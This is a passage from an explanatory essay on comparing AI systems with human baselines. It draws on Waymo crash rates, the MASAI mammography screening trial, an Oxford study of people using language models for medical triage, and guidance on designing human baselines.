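Koopman argues that the public will compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, and that this is the valid comparison. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't excuse it by pointing to years of safe driving. This argument is a good reason to investigate and correct each dangerous behaviour, as Waymo did with a recall after its cars passed stopped school buses. The case for taking the whole fleet off the road is weaker, because the human drivers who replaced it would also pass stopped school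 buses and would probably injure more people in other ways.

Shared software is a more serious difference, because a faulty update can affect thousands of cars at once. Suppose Waymo's fleet drives 5 million miles a week and an update makes injury crashes ten times as frequent for one week. That week, the cars would have injury crashes nearly twice as often as human drivers, but Waymo's all-time rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.78 per million miles, still 79% below the human rate. Koopman therefore wants companies to restart the count after each major update. Restarting would make changes in safety easier to see, but the company would have less evidence after every update, and for deaths it would never have enough.

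The risk may also fall on different people, as with the hospital patients who have complicated histories. Waymo's figures are reassuring for pedestrians and cyclists. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have been in about 93, and in 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Robotaxis could also increase the total amount of driving. Because they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they still reduce the total number of injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles that people would have driven. This seems likely, but nobody can yet do the same calculation for deaths.

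Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. The objection is fair about consent, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part, but it doesn't show that a lower death rate is irrelevant. Researchers sometimes stop a drug trial early because the new treatment is clearly better and they can no longer justify withholding it.

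### A screening trial with an accepted standard

The strongest comparison in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. The trial tested whether AI could reduce their work without causing them to miss more cancers.

Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

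The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours tends to lead to more interval cancers. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, so the AI group could pass only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the other group's was below 1.2.

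Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening narrowly passed the trial's non-inferiority test, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about 320 additional interval cancers per million women screened.

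The comparison is informative because doctors had good reasons to accept the reference. Earlier randomised trials had shown that mammography can reduce deaths from breast cancer, and reading by two radiologists was already normal practice. The two groups also came from the same programme at the same time and were assigned at random, so differences in age, equipment or ordinary care are unlikely to explain the result.

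MASAI also tested radiologists working with the software on real patients, then followed those patients to see who developed cancer. A test of the software alone on old mammograms could have shown only how well it recognised cancers that somebody had already found.

Other results were favourable but should be interpreted with some care. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

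Sensitivity rose partly because screening found more cancers of any kind. It found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, and that fall could be due to chance. Radiologists would have found some of the other additional cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Even if none of the additional cancers would ever have caused harm and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. The position paper gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

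The trial doesn't show whether AI support changes how many women die of breast cancer, which would take much longer to learn. It also doesn't show that 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 is a good level, only that the new method is unlikely to be much worse than the old one. And it tested only version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads, so a hospital that installs one can't assume that MASAI's result still holds.

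### When a good score does not carry over to use

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a University of Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, tested language models alone and with people using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of invented medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, assigned at random. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

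| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. If the researchers had compared the models alone with the control group, the models would have done much better at naming conditions, and a health service might have concluded that giving people a chatbot would help them.

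Knowledge got lost in the conversations because participants often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misunderstood participants or suggested several conditions, from which participants picked the wrong one. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did not predict the failures of the human participants, so a developer can't rely on them to avoid the expense of testing with people.

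The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the percentages may be out of date. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it at all. Even so, a buyer who knows only how a new model scores on its own doesn't know how well people will do when they use it.

### What a human baseline needs

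Many studies of language models include a human baseline that would not support a claim about people in general. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues, reviews 115 human baselines and provides recommendations and a checklist. It advises researchers to decide which population they want to draw conclusions about, recruit enough people from it, and give people and AI the same tasks under comparable conditions. It also advises them to report the uncertainty in both results and how they chose, trained and paid the participants.

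This advice is mainly for tests, where a researcher can choose both the people and the tasks. A few unmotivated volunteers can make a model look better than "humans", and so can instructions that the model gets and they don't. The same questions apply to studies of AI in use:

| Comparison | Human baseline | How well conditions match | Outcome | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Average drivers, including drunk ones | Similar streets, but not the same hours | Real crashes | Enough for injuries, too little for deaths |
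| MASAI | Two radiologists, the accepted standard | Very well, because of random assignment | Cancers that appeared after screening | Enough to rule out a 20% increase |
| Oxford study | People using their usual sources | Well, but with invented cases | Answers about what to do | Enough to show that a large benefit was unlikely |

A strength in one column can't make up for a weakness in another. Another billion miles would help to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than the average driver, but wouldn't show how safe a careful driver is. Random assignment made the groups in the Oxford study comparable, but the study still used invented illnesses rather than real ones.

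The hospital network can get most of these things right. It can randomly assign patients to Tool A or the staff, let doctors check the drafts as usual, and have reviewers count errors without knowing which summaries came from Tool A. It should also record what happens to the patients, since fewer errors don't always mean less harm. With enough summaries, the network could be confident that Tool A does better than its staff. It would still have to decide whether its staff, who make 6 serious errors per 1,000, are more like the radiologists in MASAI or the average driver as a benchmark.
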